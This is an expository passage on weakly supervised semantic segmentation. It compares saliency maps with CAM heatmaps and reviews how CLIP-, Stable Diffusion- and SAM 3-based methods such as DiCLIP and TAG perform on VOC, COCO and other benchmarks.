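Maruf and colleagues tested whether plain saliency maps could replace CAM heatmaps. These maps use the absolute gradient of the class score at every pixel, so they have the same resolution as the photo, but they are noisy. The researchers tried blurring them, averaging them over random crops of the photo, and using superpixels, which are small groups of similar neighbouring pixels that all get the same label.

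| Heatmap | Treatment | mIoU, Pascal VOC | mIoU, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | None | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Saliency map | None | 37.7% | 22.2% |
| Saliency map | Blurring | 44.0% | 25.5% |
| Saliency map | Superpixels | 49.0% | not reported |
| Average over random crops | None | 44.6% | 21.1% |
| Average over random crops | Blurring | 46.2% | 26.6% |
| Average over random crops | Superpixels | 50.4% | not reported |

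*Results from Maruf and colleagues, with the best threshold for each method.*

On VOC, even the untreated saliency maps covered 55.6% of the pixels in the parts that CAM tends to miss, compared with 43.7% for CAM, but they also marked more background. Averaging the saliency maps over crops nearly closed this gap in precision, but without superpixels their mIoU was only 0.9 points above CAM's. Superpixels added another 5.8 points by using edges in the photo. CAM was not given superpixels, so the comparison doesn't show whether saliency maps would still be ahead if it had been. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, CAM stayed ahead of every version tested.

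### Current results

Researchers kept using Grad-CAM heatmaps as seeds after they replaced ordinary classifiers with CLIP. CLIP can score how well a photo matches a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and Grad-CAM can use this score as its target. CLIP-ES (2023) and WeCLIP (2024) get their first heatmaps this way.

Newer methods often skip the gradients. DiCLIP compares each patch vector $P_{ij}$ directly with the vector $T_c$ that CLIP computes for the class name:

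$$M^c_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}\cdot T_c}{\lVert P_{ij}\rVert\,\lVert T_c\rVert}.$$

CLIP was trained on whole images, so its patch vectors don't locate objects very precisely. DiCLIP therefore adds attention maps from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to CLIP's attention in the last three layers. It also generates 50 pictures of each class and compares the input photo's patches with features from those pictures.

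The strongest recent results come from methods built on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a family of models trained on a very large collection of masks. The original SAM outlines whatever the user points to but doesn't name it. SAM 3 takes a phrase and returns masks of the objects it describes, so it needs no heatmap. *TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves SAM 3 unchanged and adds small modules, trained only on image-level labels, that adjust how it uses the class names.

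| Method | Where the location comes from | Seeds, VOC | Final masks, VOC | Final masks, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCAM (2022) | CAM | 54.8 | not listed | not listed |
| CLIP-ES (2023) | Grad-CAM on CLIP | 70.8 | 72.2 | 45.4 |
| WeCLIP (2024) | Grad-CAM on CLIP | 75.4 | 76.4 | 47.1 |
| MoRe (2025) | Vision transformer without CLIP | 77.0 | 76.4 | 47.4 |
| DiCLIP (2026) | CLIP patches and Stable Diffusion | 78.2 | 78.8 | 48.7 |
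| SAM 3, unchanged | SAM 3 | none | 83.5 | 63.5* |
| TAG (2026) | SAM 3 | none | 89.5 | 67.6* |

*mIoU in per cent, from Yang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues. Seeds are from the training photos, final masks from the validation photos. \*COCO 2017; the other COCO results use the larger 2014 validation set.*

TAG has the highest scores here, with 89.5% on VOC and 67.6% on COCO 2017, but none of that accuracy comes from a heatmap. SAM 3 alone scores 83.5% on VOC, and training on image-level labels adds 6.0 points there and 4.1 on COCO. The result is weakly supervised only on the new dataset, because SAM 3 had already learned from masks in other data.

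In the other pipelines, it's harder to tell how much each component contributes. CLIP-ES's seeds score 16 points higher than ReCAM's, but the two also use different types of network. MoRe reaches 77.0 without CLIP, so CLIP can't be essential for good seeds. In DiCLIP, combining CLIP's patches with Stable Diffusion's attention maps gives 72.0. Comparing the patches with features from generated pictures raises this to 74.0, and a trained version of that comparison reaches 78.2. A conditional random field also improves the final masks by 1.7 points on VOC and 1.1 on COCO.

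The segmentation network trained at the end can matter as much as the seeds. Zhu and colleagues list a 2024 pipeline by Yang and Gong that uses both CLIP and SAM. With a ResNet-101, it scores 77.3 on VOC and 48.6 on COCO 2014. Replacing only the ResNet-101 with Swin-L, a large transformer, raises the scores to 82.6 and 55.4, which puts the pipeline ahead of the newer DiCLIP.

Eshghi and colleagues also describe methods that use DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to identify which parts of a photo belong together. No two pipelines compared here differ only in whether they use DINO, so the scores don't show how many points it adds.

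TAG largely reverses the original procedure. Kolesnikov and Lampert started with a classifier that could identify the objects in a photo, and had to find their outlines. SAM 3 usually finds the outlines but can get the names wrong. In one photo, it outlined a cushion with an IoU of 93.2% but labeled it a pillow. When Zhu and colleagues kept SAM 3's masks but gave them the correct class names, its mIoU on ADE20K's scene photos rose by 47.2 points. Image-level labels are well suited to fixing such errors because they identify the objects in the photo.

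How much the labels help depends on the images. On iSAID, a set of aerial photos, unchanged SAM 3 reaches 27.6% mIoU, and TAG raises this to 61.4%. The image-level labels don't have to come from human annotators, since a version of TAG that gets them from a multimodal language model reaches 57.4%.
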